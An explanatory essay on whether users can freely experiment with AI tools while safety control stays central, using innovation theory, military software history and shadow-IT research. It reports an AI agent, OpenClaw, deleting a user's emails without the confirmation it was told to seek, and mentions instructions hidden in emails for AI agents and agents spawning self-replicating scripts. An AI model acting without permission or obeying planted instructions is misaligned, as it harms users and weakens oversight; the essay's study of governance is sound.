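# Can users experiment freely with AI tools while safety control stays central?

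## Why user experimentation and central control conflict

User experimentation means that users try out, adapt or build AI tools without instruction from those in charge of the technology. Central control means that one body decides on access, limits and withdrawal for many users. Most organisations that take up AI want some of each, because users keep finding uses that nobody planned for, but a single user's experiment can also leak a client file or wreck a shared system. Researchers who study innovation have long tended to disagree with those who study industrial accidents about whether the two can coexist.

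Suppose an employee spends an hour a day on email. She connects an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal) to her work mailbox and tells it to sort, answer and delete messages. If it works, she saves over two hundred hours a year without needing a meeting to approve it. But the mailbox also contains her colleagues' salaries and her clients' contracts, and the agent can now send mail in her name.

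Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran an experiment much like this in early 2026 with an open-source agent called OpenClaw. The agent had managed a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, and she had told it to confirm before acting. On her real inbox, it started deleting emails without asking. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The OECD incident monitor entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were lost. Yue's explanation, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, was that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, when an agent shortens its record of a long job to make room for more. She had found a flaw, meaning a condition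 or behaviour that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy. The lost mail made it an incident, an event in which an AI system has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy.

Users also discover useful abilities. Anthropic launched Claude Code in 2025 as an agent for programmers, but The Decoder reported that a surprising number of non-programmers used it to tidy folders, remove duplicate files and write spreadsheet formulas. Others used it to file taxes and monitor tomato plants, according to Fortune (2026). This was a capability surprise, meaning an ability of an AI system, useful or dangerous, that its developer or manager did not know it had until someone found it in use. Anthropic responded with Cowork, a version for desk work, and credits the people who had repurposed the coding tool, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026).

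### Three kinds of centre

"The centre" can mean a developer, an employer or a government, and they hold different levers.

The developer trains the model and builds its safeguards. If it also hosts the model, it can change the model's behaviour for every user at once or close an account. An employer, or a command in the armed forces, controls accounts, networks and devices. It can refuse an agent a login to the mail server, but it usually cannot change how the model behaves. A government can use law to forbid a release, require reports or make someone liable. The law can bind people who have signed no contract, but a government can rarely act within hours.

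In the mailbox case, the employer could have blocked the connection beforehand, and the developer could have changed how the agent keeps standing instructions. Neither measure was much use once the deletion started, when only Yue could shut the agent off and had to get to another room to do it. With open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, the developer has no way to shut the model off.

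### What users know

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, makes the best-developed case for leaving users alone. In *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), he defines users as people or firms that expect to benefit from using a product, and manufacturers as those that expect to benefit from selling it. He argues that users are the first to develop many, and perhaps most, new products. In the studies he gathered, between 10 and nearly 40 percent of users had developed or modified a product, though about half of those studies were not designed to measure how common this is. A later survey of a representative sample of British consumers estimated that 6.2 percent, or about 3 million people, had done so, which is probably the safer figure for the general public.

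Most of the innovators are what von Hippel calls lead users, people who have a need before most others do and stand to gain a lot from a solution. His example is a group of windsurfers in Hawaii who had begun jumping waves in the 1970s and kept losing their boards in mid-air. Manufacturers were not looking for a solution because they did not have the problem themselves. One of the windsurfers remembered an experimental board with footstraps and tried it, and within days about ten friends had straps of their own.

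The centre may struggle to learn what people need by asking them because, as von Hippel argues, knowledge of needs is "sticky", meaning hard to move from the place where it arose. *User Learning, "Sticky Information," and User-Based Design* (von Hippel, 1995) adds that needs often change quickly because users learn as they go. The employee with the mailbox may not know which messages she can safely hand over until she has watched an agent get some of them wrong. Some evidence suggests that this kind of knowledge matters with AI too. Anthropic found that sessions with its coding agent succeed more often the more a person knows about the subject of the work, although the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest.

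Von Hippel also found that users often give their inventions away, gaining reputation and receiving improvements from others in return. But they share mostly with other users, and his theory gives no reason to expect them to tell the IT department. Users who expect a reprimand have a good reason not to, which is one cause of shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work without approval. And when users discover a way around a model's safeguards, sharing it freely spreads the danger.

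When will users innovate and when will producers? Baldwin and von Hippel (2011), in *Modeling a Paradigm Shift*, reduce the question to two inequalities. Let *v* be what a design is worth to one user, after the costs of producing it and of any transactions, and let *d* be the cost of designing it. The user goes ahead if

*v* > *d*.

A producer selling *Q* copies at price *p*, again net of production and transaction costs, goes ahead if

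*pQ* > *d* + *c*,

where *c* is the cost of communication: finding out what buyers want and telling them about the product. A lone user pays no *c*, because designer and customer are the same person.

Suppose the saved hour is worth $8,000 to the employee over a year. She would not pay $15,000 for a custom program, but she would spend an evening instructing an agent. A software firm that could sell the same thing to a thousand people at $50 each would have $50,000 to cover design and communication, so it may or may not build it. As the design cost *d* falls, projects that only a large firm could once justify become worthwhile for individuals. Baldwin and von Hippel wrote about personal computers and the internet, but AI tools cut design costs further, so managers should expect more experiments whatever their policy.

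According to Lindsay's *War Upon the Map* (2006), the theory also predicts that production moves from users to manufacturers once many people's needs are well understood and dealing with a supplier becomes cheap. Cowork fits that pattern. Lindsay also notes that researchers had tested the theory only on private citizens and corporate employees, and that a military hierarchy is much less hospitable. Its members change jobs every few years, and their superiors rate them on something other than software. He tested the theory on FalconView, a mapping program that began among Air National Guard F-16 users, and found that they needed organisational as well as technical skill.

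### What only the centre can see

Neither inequality has a term for harm to other people. The employee weighs her hour against her evening, and she may not even have thought of her colleagues, whose salaries are in the mailbox. The theory predicts behaviour uncomfortably well, and this omission seems to me a gap only if one reads the theory as advice.

A central operator can also see patterns across users. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* sampled 1.2 million sessions from three weeks of May 2026 and sorted them into 20 categories of work, of which "business process and operations" was the largest. No single user could have produced that breakdown. Similarly, if an agent drops an instruction in forty people's mailboxes, each person sees what looks like a one-off error, and only someone with all forty cases can tell that the fault recurs. The central data is less detailed, however.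 The user who requested a status update can judge whether it was accurate, but a category label doesn't show this.

A security team may also know about threats that employees can't see. For example, it may have learned from other firms that criminals have begun hiding instructions to AI agents inside emails that look ordinary to employees.

### Perrow's dilemma

Each side lacks something the other has, which is a reason to let both decide, but the sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that this was possible in the systems where it matters most. He based his theory of "normal accidents" on the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* summarizes the theory.

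Perrow sorts systems by two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with no slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Three Mile Island had both properties. The operators could have handled any one of its four failures on its own, but the failures coincided, and misleading instrument readings led the operators to follow their training in a way that made things worse. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

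The two properties require different people to have authority. When events move fast and in a fixed order, the people at the top should decide because only they can see the whole system. But if small failures combine in odd ways, only the operators close to them can understand what is happening, so the decisions should be theirs. A system with both properties needs both arrangements, and Perrow thought it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" to combine them. He found that risky systems usually erred towards centralisation, though he granted that a fast central response had advantages. The only solution he saw was to redesign the system and accept the loss of efficiency.

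How far this applies to AI depends on what the tool is allowed to do. An employee who asks a chatbot for a draft and reads it before sending works in a loosely coupled system, something like Perrow's university. If the tool may delete and send messages by itself, the coupling tightens. If forty colleagues' agents answer one another's mail, the system also becomes complex, and the dilemma applies. But coupling is partly a matter of choice. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled when separation rules and narrow routes put more room between aircraft. A mail server that keeps deleted messages for thirty days also loosens the coupling, because users have time to recover what an agent wrongly deleted.

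### The reply from the aircraft carriers

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) thought that some organisations had already solved Perrow's problem. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, they followed two US aircraft carriers through training and deployment. A carrier is formally a steep hierarchy, but they found that it was much flatter during flight operations. Officers settled the next day's plan by argument and negotiation, and appealed to their superiors only when they were stuck. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately. Superiors might criticise his judgement afterwards, but they did not penalise him for being wrong and often congratulated him publicly for being right.

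The crew of the *Enterprise* had set the gear that catches landing aircraft about a million times during 250,000 landings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. As many as a dozen people listened in on each setting. The navy was open to new methods, but crews tended to change a procedure only after some unit had demonstrated and documented an improvement in the field.

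On this account, the centre can hold authority most of the time, and authority can move to whoever has the knowledge at critical moments. That would suit AI users very well, but it was hard to make this work on a ship.

Training came first. Nearly the whole crew turned over every forty months or so, and the ship coped by having almost everyone both teach and learn. When the navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise. An office worker can connect an AI agent to a mailbox with no preparation and without a dozen colleagues listening in.

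Another difficulty is that the people involved may not share safety as their main aim. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when the main goal was launching and landing aircraft safely and a captain could cancel flying in bad weather without giving up much. Most organisations exist for some purpose other than safety. The employee wants to save an hour, and her manager probably wants that too.

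AI tools also change faster than carrier technology did. Dulac and colleagues count only a few major changes in nearly 75 years of carrier aviation. Rochlin and colleagues would stress how much crews had to relearn when jets and angled decks arrived, but that relearning took years. Claude Code went from a programmers' tool to the basis of an office product in about a year. People who use AI agents cannot have the nearly complete technical knowledge that the carrier crews had, because the agents keep changing.

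Dulac and colleagues go further and deny that the carriers were a counterexample to Perrow. Aircraft can wait or divert, so the system has slack. They also note that the sailor can stop a landing but cannot order one. When people make wider decisions independently, the results can be bad. Before the Zeebrugge ferry accident, those responsible for ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers and scheduling each made decisions without knowing how they would combine with the others'.

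Roberts later acknowledged in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units in the original research may not have been representative of the larger organisations around them. Even good habits can be fragile. APSF (2003), a patient-safety newsletter, describes how the crew of a US submarine lost its culture of reliability within hours. A sonar operator and a technician did not question their commanding officer, although their jobs required them to, and the submarine hit a Japanese fishing boat.

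The critics have the stronger argument about AI. The carriers show that a strict hierarchy can give everyone the right to stop something, but not that untrained people with a fast-changing tool can safely make whatever decisions they like. The right to stop something is easy to copy. It requires a working off switch, which Yue did not have on her phone, and a promise not to punish false alarms. The right to start something new is harder to grant, and how freely an organisation can grant it depends on how much slack it has built around the tool.

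### What would count as coexistence

An organisation can claim to have both free experimentation and central control even when its staff have stopped experimenting or continue without its knowledge, so the claim needs tests that could show it to be false.

The first test is whether useful experiments continue. A manager can count the new uses that people try and keep, and measure how long people wait to try an idea. If the wait is three months, most people will drop the idea or stop asking. The second test is whether the centre prevents serious harm or stops it soon enough to matter, including harm to people who never chose to take part. Small failures should not count against the arrangement, since an experiment that can never go wrong is unlikely to teach anyone much. The centre could easily pass the second test alone by banning experiments, or the first alone, at least for a while, by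 neglecting to supervise them.

The remaining test is whether users' discoveries, both useful and alarming, reach the centre in time for someone to act on them. This is the hardest to measure, because a lack of reports can mean that users found nothing or that they were afraid to report what they found. A manager can get some idea by listing the unexpected capabilities and flaws that came to light in a year and checking whether the centre first heard of each one from the user who found it or from an incident.

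## What armed forces learned from letting users build

Until the mid-2000s, scholars of military change knew much more about reforms that began with ministers and senior officers than about those that began with units in the field. Lindsay attributes part of this gap to the cases they studied, mostly tanks, aircraft carriers and nuclear missiles, which industry builds. Troops could only modify such equipment, as American soldiers did in the Second World War when they turned German beach obstacles into hedge cutters for their tanks. Software is different because users can write programs on the same office computers that run them, and copying a program costs almost nothing.

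Researchers have since followed several cases closely. Superiors in the armed forces can forbid a tool, but users badly want tools that work because mistakes can kill people.

### How pilots built FalconView

Before an attack mission, a pilot has to work out the route, fuel, weather, radio frequencies, enemy air defences and much else. In the 1970s, American air crews did this with paper charts, protractors and scissors, and drew turns by tracing around coins. When home computers appeared, some pilots bought them with their own money and wrote programs to do the calculations.

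In 1981, a US Air Force general met two young captains, Jake Thorn and Jerry Fleming, who were writing software on a hobbyist computer. He asked whether it could plan a flight. Thorn said it could, although it couldn't yet, and got a month to prepare a demonstration. The demonstration went well enough that the general set out to give every squadron in his command a microcomputer. Two years later, Thorn, Fleming and a third captain wrote a fuller program called FPLAN. Their wives typed in each update to the airfield data, and copies went out by mail on floppy disks.

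Meanwhile, the Air Force was buying official planning systems. The 1986 model was the size of a refrigerator and took four people to lift. Many squadrons had none, and the rest shared one among about two dozen jets. Crews avoided the machine when they could, but nothing else could load the data cartridge that plugged into newer aircraft. Two majors in the Air National Guard, a reserve force that was among the last to get equipment, therefore built a device that loaded the cartridge from an ordinary PC. The command responsible for the official system considered the device unsafe, but squadron commanders ignored its protests because crews found the device more reliable than the official machine.

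Robert Sandford, one of the two majors, expected the next official system to be no better. He wanted maps, route planning and cartridge loading on a single laptop, and he found unspent money at the end of a budget year. Engineers told him that PCs were too slow to display maps, but he replied that they would be fast enough by the time anyone finished the software. John Pyles of the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) agreed to try, for about $475,000. They signed the contract in September 1993, and F-16 crews had a tested version of FalconView by the following June.

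Sandford and Pyles kept the first version narrow because they had watched official systems try to serve every aircraft at once and satisfy nobody. Crews of transport aircraft wanted the software too, but had to wait. Paid engineers wrote most of FalconView, and users decided what it should do. Sandford, who still flew regularly, sometimes wrote working code to show the engineers what he meant.

By 1997, FalconView had an estimated 13,000 users. That year the Air Force fired the director of the rival official programme and told the programme to adopt the package of planning tools that included FalconView. In the naval services, Marine major John Bennett mailed hundreds of discs to "beta users" before anyone had certified the software. Network managers would delete it from one squadron computer and later find it on several more. The Navy approved it in 1998 and the Army in 2002, according to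 GTRI's *The Bird's Eye* (2014).

People then found uses for FalconView unrelated to planning flights. The US Forest Service tracked fires with it. Military police in Iraq showed its satellite images to detainees who could not read maps but could point to a building. Lindsay also describes a wartime adaptation that began with Predator drone operators, who could see little beyond their camera's narrow view. In 2001, contractors delivered a system that showed one drone's position at a time, on special machines in the command centre. By July 2002, an Air Force Reserve officer, Paul Hastert, had worked out how to feed the drone's signal into FalconView as if it came from a GPS receiver. By February 2003, any FalconView computer on the military's secret network could show several drones at once.

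### The billion-dollar replacement

The Defense Department responded to FalconView's success by launching a replacement in 1998, the Joint Mission Planning System (JMPS), intended for aviators in all the services. The department had a reasonable case for replacing FalconView, because a Carnegie Mellon study had found the package well designed but too dependent on particular people to be the official system.

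Northrop Grumman won the JMPS contract in 1999, with $50 million and a plan to reproduce what the existing package did within eighteen months. The hundreds of engineers and managers who joined spent most of their effort coordinating with one another. By early 2006, JMPS still had no certified operational version. Lindsay expected it to cost over $1 billion in its first decade, while all versions of FalconView since 1993 had cost about $20 million.

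He argues that the officials copied the wrong thing. FalconView's supporters had won their early arguments by comparing cheap PCs with clumsy Unix machines, because that was easy to explain to a general. Officials concluded that they had been buying the wrong kind of computer. They overlooked how FalconView was developed, by programmers who talked to air crews often, sometimes daily, and released small improvements that already worked. To share a plan, a FalconView user emailed a small file, much like a Word document. JMPS met the written requirement, but sharing a plan took a database server and a complicated sequence of mouse clicks.

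The cost comparison overstates FalconView's advantage. JMPS had to do more in aviation, including supporting advanced aircraft such as the F-22 that could not fly without it, and FalconView's ageing design could not have done all of this. The $20 million also presumably excludes the evenings pilots worked unpaid. Thorn, who ran JMPS until 2002, later estimated that FalconView's methods could have delivered all of JMPS for $200 million. That is only one man's judgement in hindsight, but it compares costs for the same system and still suggests a saving of four-fifths.

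Lindsay's own involvement may have influenced his account. He used FalconView as a naval officer, and in an exchange published by Grauer, Biddle and colleagues in *Roundtable XII-9* (2021), he described himself as an amateur developer of extensions for it. He was surprised that no reviewer had asked whether this explained his optimism. Some of his main witnesses had worked on both the official and the unofficial systems, which helps balance his account, but nobody has written an equally detailed history from the JMPS office's side.

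FalconView and JMPS largely merged. When the original mapping software for JMPS ran into trouble, the Georgia Tech team got a contract to supply FalconView's instead. By 2014, GTRI counted about 80,000 users and expected FalconView to become part of the core of JMPS, though its count deserves some caution because GTRI makes the product.

### How the pilots won backing

FalconView needed protection at first, and got it from parts of the same organisation that were outside the Air Force's main chain of command. The Air National Guard and later the Air Force Reserve paid for the project, so the managers of the official programme could complain but could not cut off the money. This gave FalconView time to show results.

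Several supporters also worked on both official and unofficial projects. Thorn managed spending on an official system while helping to develop and distribute FalconView, the unofficial one. He wanted to reform the official programme, whereas Sandford wanted to avoid it, and they quarrelled over how independent FalconView should be. For a time, Thorn tried to slow FalconView down. But he knew how badly crews needed something that worked, and he could negotiate with officials who would not have listened to Sandford.

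Continuity was harder, because an invention tends to be abandoned when its inventor moves to another posting. The engineers at Georgia Tech stayed, and Mike Bartgis, a navigator who championed the software in Washington, could keep his post for eight years because the Guard had different personnel rules. He ran a newsletter, and the annual users' conference grew from about a dozen officers in 1993 to more than 1,100 people in 2000.

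The services funded the project in small amounts, mostly under $200,000, when they wanted new features. Every three months or so, Pyles had to call one of the officers and warn that the work was about to run out. This was nerve-racking and left little money for rebuilding the software's foundations, but it meant the team had to keep pleasing its users. From 2000, the team also published interfaces that let users add their own functions, so it could support a large and varied group of users with no more than twenty staff.

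A program called Quiver also met a real need, but its fate shows how much this backing mattered. An intelligence officer on the carrier *Kitty Hawk* designed it to manage information about targets and threats, and Lindsay helped to improve it. Intelligence staff and air crews liked it. The Navy's technology command disliked it because it competed with an expensive official system and lay outside the command's control. Quiver had no protected sponsor and no supporters with long postings. The command decided to copy some of its features into its own product and wait for Quiver's advocates to move on. A later version helped Navy SEALs manage intelligence during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but it declined after it moved into official channels.

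### Why users disguised their software

Lindsay sets out what each way of producing software does well and badly:

| | Users build it | Formal procurement |
|---|---|---|
| **Strengths** | Clear purpose and enthusiasm; first-hand knowledge of the work; low cost; quick small improvements; free sharing that attracts more improvements | Plenty of money, staff and time; technical expertise; control of versions and upkeep; official standing |
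| **Weaknesses** | Security, reliability and compatibility problems for others; poor documentation, training and maintenance; short postings, other duties and little money | Users' scattered interests carry little weight; requirements lose touch with the work; contractors and politicians pursue their own gain; bargaining and coordination cost a great deal |

The first weakness on the users' side is that they may harm other people, which von Hippel's theory does not consider. The military responded by requiring managers to test and certify all software on its computers. Certification also moves the blame for a failure from the local manager to the certifying agency. A manager who allows an uncertified program bears the risk personally, while the benefits are spread across the organisation. Lindsay therefore expects even competent managers to refuse such programs too often.

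Their refusals did not stop people from building software. The certified list included Microsoft Office but no proper programming tools, so users wrote their programs inside Office documents. Quiver contained thousands of lines of code, but it officially counted as "just an Access database", so the Navy's technology command had no grounds to ban it.

Hastert did the same after September 2001, when he found he had little chance of getting an unauthorised program onto the networks of the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia. He wrote a tool that moved intelligence data into FalconView and passed it off as a Word file. Staff began using it about two days into Operation Anaconda, a 2002 battle in Afghanistan, when they could no longer keep track of their data. Hastert changed the tool almost daily at their request. An officer who helped manage the battle said the tool had saved lives "countless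 times".

It was probably better that the rule failed, but the security staff had good reasons to want to know what was running on a secret network, and the rule left them knowing less. They could have learned more from a register of what people had built than from a list of permitted file types. They also had reason to worry about informal software. Someone on the FalconView team put the video game Doom on the installation disc, where it stayed for three years until a squadron's security managers objected. Someone could have used the same disc to smuggle in harmful software.

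### When improvisation helps and when it harms

Lindsay later tried to state more generally when users' improvisation helps a military organisation, in his 2020 book *Information Technology and Military Power*. According to a review of the same title in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, he calls a problem "constrained" if it involves a few simple, well-defined and stable things, and "unconstrained" if it involves many ambiguous and changing ones. He calls a solution "institutionalised" if the organisation closely regulates what its units do, and "organic" if units can organise themselves and adapt.

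Performance improves when the solution suits the problem. In 1940, the Royal Air Force used a standard system of radar stations, observers and control rooms to defend one island against bombers. Lindsay calls this managed practice. In adaptive practice, the problem is unconstrained and users develop the solution themselves. Drone crews and their colleagues, for example, gradually changed their methods, hit targets more accurately and killed fewer civilians.

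A mismatch between how an organisation works and the problem it faces does damage. The Navy SEAL unit Lindsay served with in Iraq in 2007 and 2008 kept hunting individual targets, by his account, while the wider campaign depended on understanding local society. He calls this insulated practice, because routine cuts the organisation off from a changing situation. In the opposite mistake, problematic practice, people keep inventing their own solutions to a stable problem that needs a shared one. Success doesn't last, because opponents respond to whatever works and change the problem. Grossman, in *Book Review*, adds that this makes it hard to identify which factors cause improvement or decline.

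The theory's most useful implication for someone who manages AI tools is that one policy will not suit the whole organisation. How staff log in to an agent is a fairly constrained problem, and having many home-made login systems would be inconvenient and dangerous. But nobody yet knows what the agent is good for in each department, so people there need the freedom to experiment.

The evidence for the theory is limited. Two of the reviewers brought together by Grauer and colleagues objected that the four case studies illustrate the theory without testing it. Lindsay largely agreed, saying his method was better suited to building theories. Derek Reveron, who contributed to the same roundtable as Grossman, wanted to see how conventional forces in the same province had fared compared with the SEALs. Anyone can say after a failure that the solution did not fit the problem, but the theory is harder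 to apply in practice because a manager has to decide beforehand which kind of problem it is.

### Armoured trucks and roadside bombs

An idea that works in one unit still has to reach the others. *Cyber Beyond Third Offset* (Schneider and Kollars, 2017) compares two routes. In Vietnam, US Army truck convoys had little protection against ambushes. The drivers of the 8th Transportation Group worked out their own defences, including trucks fitted with armour and guns, in what became known as the hardened convoy. They passed equipment and tactics to other transport units, often from truck to truck. Commanders in the country supported this, although it was unorthodox.

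Roadside bombs in Iraq posed a different problem because the enemy kept changing them. When soldiers learned to deal with pressure plates, the bombers switched to mobile phones and then to heat triggers. The Pentagon set up a central organisation that paired people who had faced the bombs with scientists and test laboratories in the United States. Another office, the Rapid Equipping Force, worked directly with soldiers in the field. Central staff ran the work but started from what soldiers told them.

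Schneider and Kollars describe these as horizontal and vertical routes, and they think a successful organisation needs both. They give no casualty figures, so we cannot tell from their comparison whether either route saved more lives. It does suggest that the choice of route should depend on whether users can copy the solution themselves. A driver can copy another driver's armour, but countering a new electronic trigger takes equipment and expertise that his unit lacks. AI users have both kinds of problem. They can share a good way of instructing an agent with each other, but they have to take a fault in the model itself to the developer.

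Sharing between units has limits even where copying is easy. Schneider, in the roundtable with Grossman, draws on Kollars's research to argue that the armoured trucks could not have spread beyond small pockets without a link to official support. FalconView's history supports this. But in both convoy cases soldiers were under attack, so commanders had an obvious reason to listen. An accounts department that builds a useful spreadsheet agent may find it harder to get attention.

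### The Black Hawk shootdown

The strongest military evidence against local freedom is an accident on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, the crews were experienced, and controllers in a radar aircraft were responsible for both flights. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident* that two years of investigation identified no single cause. One official who knew the inquiries said there were more than 130 mistakes.

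Some of these began as reasonable adjustments. Orders required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before other allied aircraft entered it. The helicopters made so many trips to a town just inside the zone that they had an official exception, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. Inside the zone, the helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency used for the journey there instead of switching to the zone's own frequency. The operation's commander later testified that his staff had presented this to him as a safety measure, because the Army's helicopters lacked the Air Force's jam-resistant radios. The fighter pilots had instructions to switch their radios to an ordinary mode for several types of aircraft with older equipment, but not for the Black Hawk. The rules about when to fire had also become simpler as people passed them on in briefings, and some pilots no longer knew all the requirements.

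Scott Snook, who wrote a book about the shootdown, called this process practical drift. People adapt a shared rule in ways that make sense for their own work, and over months or years their practice moves away from what everyone else assumes it to be. This does little harm while the units have little to do with each other. But when they suddenly depend on one another, each expects the others to follow the original rule. In Perrow's terms, the system has become tightly coupled without warning.

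More obedience would have helped, but only partly. The lead fighter pilot did not report an unidentified aircraft to the commander aboard the radar plane or wait for his approval, and he fired after a poor visual check. But the helicopters' early entry was authorised, and the operation's leaders knew which radio frequency they had chosen. Nobody had the job of telling the other people in the same airspace. The controllers had been tracking the helicopters and could have warned the fighter pilots that friendly aircraft were there, but they did not. The accident is therefore a poor argument for simply giving the centre more authority, because the centre already had plenty and did not use what it knew.

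Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking radar onto them and said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighter pilots, according to testimony that Leveson and colleagues take from a book by the mother of one of the officers killed. The Army's helicopters got new radios after the shootdown.

### How far the military cases apply to AI

A manager can't use these cases to estimate how likely a user's experiment is to succeed. FalconView is well known because it spread, and the Black Hawk case is well known because people died. Nobody has counted the programs that disappeared when a pilot changed jobs, or the local habits that never hurt anyone. Lindsay thought that military users' inventions were usually suppressed or neglected.

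The military inventions were also safer to try than many AI agents are, partly because users bore the risk of their own mistakes. A transport navigator could fly with unfinished software, as Bartgis put it, because a mistake would put the navigator's own wings at risk. Badly fitted armour endangers the crew who fitted it. But an employee whose agent sends her clients' contracts to the wrong address may hardly suffer at all. FalconView also mostly displayed information, which a person could check against a chart or the view from the cockpit. The exception was the cartridge, which carried data straight into the aircraft's computers, and the official programme first raised the question of safety over the cartridge loader. An agent that can pay invoices is more like the cartridge, because its mistakes can take effect before a person checks them.

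Practical drift is likely to be worse with AI. The drift over northern Iraq required people to change their habits, and they presumably knew they were doing so. With a hosted AI model, the developer can change how an agent behaves without users changing anything. A team that wrote sensible rules for its agent in January may be relying on an agent that behaves quite differently by June, and so may another team whose agent reads the first team's messages.

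The lessons about organisation transfer more easily, because they concern people and budgets. An AI tool that an employee builds will also need a sponsor whom the technology department cannot immediately overrule, and someone to maintain it after its inventor leaves. The history of disguised software is probably the most relevant. Hastert had to know how to program to hide a tool inside a Word file. An office worker can now build one by typing a page of instructions into a chatbot that her employer has already approved, and no list of permitted software will show that it exists.

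## Finding out which AI tools people already use

An employer who writes rules about AI before finding out what staff already use is likely to write the wrong ones. Suppose a firm forbids staff to paste client data into public chatbots. The accounts team stopped doing that months ago and now uses an agent that logs in to the invoicing system with a clerk's password. The rule doesn't cover the agent because whoever wrote the rule didn't know about it.

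Firms often seem not to know how much unapproved technology their staff use. In *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019) reviewed 107 studies of technology that business units run for themselves, and report that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much of it is unapproved. Once a firm finds an unapproved tool, it can shut it down, replace it, hand it to the technology department or leave it with the team that uses it. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) point out that a firm can do none of this with a tool it hasn't found.

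### From pasted text to borrowed passwords

Shadow AI is a form of shadow IT, which covers any hardware or software that people use for work without the technology department's approval. Klotz and colleagues use "shadow IT" only for covert activity. They call software that a sales team runs with the technology department's knowledge "business-managed IT", so telling the department about a tool can be enough to stop it being shadow IT.

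The first worries about shadow AI were about text people pasted into chatbots. In 2023, a Samsung engineer uploaded confidential source code to ChatGPT to get help with a faulty database, according to Korean reports relayed by Fortune (2023). The leak was limited to what the engineer uploaded. An agent running under the engineer's login could have opened, changed or sent elsewhere any file the engineer had access to.

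Canale and Soulis describe how agents can install software, schedule scripts and call outside services with all the rights of the person who started them. The firm's records may attribute all of this to the employee, so an investigator can struggle to tell the employee's actions from the agent's. The scripts may keep running after the employee has forgotten about them, and some call an AI model themselves and can create more scripts.

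Canale and Soulis describe the build-up with a simple model. Let *X*ₜ be the number of unapproved scripts and automations in a firm in month *t*, and *A*ₜ the number of employees who use unapproved agents. Each of those employees creates ρ new items a month. A share δ of all items disappears each month, because the firm removes them or people abandon them. A share φ of the items are agents in their own right, and each of these creates σ more items a month. Then

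*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)*X*ₜ + ρ*A*ₜ.

If δ is larger than σφ, the number of items eventually levels off. Suppose every employee uses an agent and creates one item every two months (ρ = 0.5), σφ is 0.10, and 15 percent of items disappear each month (δ = 0.15). The total settles at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 items per employee. If only 5 percent disappear each month (δ = 0.05), the total grows exponentially.

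Canale and Soulis chose these numbers for illustration. They know of no measurement of σ, and a real firm would run out of useful tasks to automate, so the model can't predict how fast shadow AI will grow. But it shows what a firm loses when it can't find the tools, because δ then depends entirely on people getting bored with them.

### Why people avoid the technology department

The research that Klotz and colleagues reviewed, published between 2000 and 2018, puts much of the blame on the firm. Forty-one percent of the studies mention shortcomings in the official systems, and the same share mention poor understanding between the technology department and the rest of the business. About a fifth mention slow responses to requests. These percentages count how many studies raised each theme, so they don't measure how common each cause is. Most of the research consists of interviews and case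 studies, and 22 of the 107 items contain no data.

According to Raković, Sakal and colleagues in *Shadow IT*, people turn to shadow IT mainly for non-routine problems that the official system has no function for. Motives also seem to have shifted from convenience to keeping the business running, and then to improving how people work, based on a review of 67 studies, *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*.

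A third of the studies in Klotz and colleagues' review report gains in productivity, and a quarter report more innovation. At one firm, employees built a web platform that handled construction drawings, orders and calculations for sales staff and engineers. But a third of the studies report security and privacy risks. The people who benefit may not share this worry. In one study, all ten IT managers described security threats, while only four of ten business managers were concerned. Shadow systems also tend to depend on the one or two employees who built them, as the pilots' early flight-planning programs did.

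Tools that users build can contain mistakes that nobody looks for. A wrong formula in a home-made spreadsheet may produce plausible figures for years. Klotz and colleagues cite studies that link shadow systems to errors and inconsistent data, but they also cite evidence that people perform better with tools they built themselves and rate those tools more highly. These findings are compatible, because a tool can suit its builder's work well and still contain a mistake. A builder who is proud of the tool may also be slow to look for one.

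A better official system may not bring people back. In one of the reviewed studies, people who used shadow systems considered the official system just as useful as their colleagues did. Training may not be enough either. Another study found that 80 percent of the employees who broke IT standards didn't know they were doing so. Training might help them, but Klotz and colleagues warn that people who understand the risks don't necessarily stop.

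### What the surveys measure

Several organisations have tried to estimate how common shadow AI is. One is Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to executives. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reported the results of a survey by Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services. *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported the findings of Project NANDA, a research team at MIT. Canale and Soulis cite another global study from 2025.

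| Survey | Sample and date | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries, first quarter of 2026 | People with company AI who also use personal AI tools for work | 88% |
| Lenovo, via HCAMag | 6,000 full-time employees of organisations with at least 1,000 workers, 12 countries, December 2025 and January 2026 | Workers who use AI outside the IT department's oversight | One-fifth to one-third |
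| Project NANDA, via Lichtenberg | Interviews at 52 organisations and answers from 153 senior leaders, 2025 | Firms with official subscriptions | 40% |
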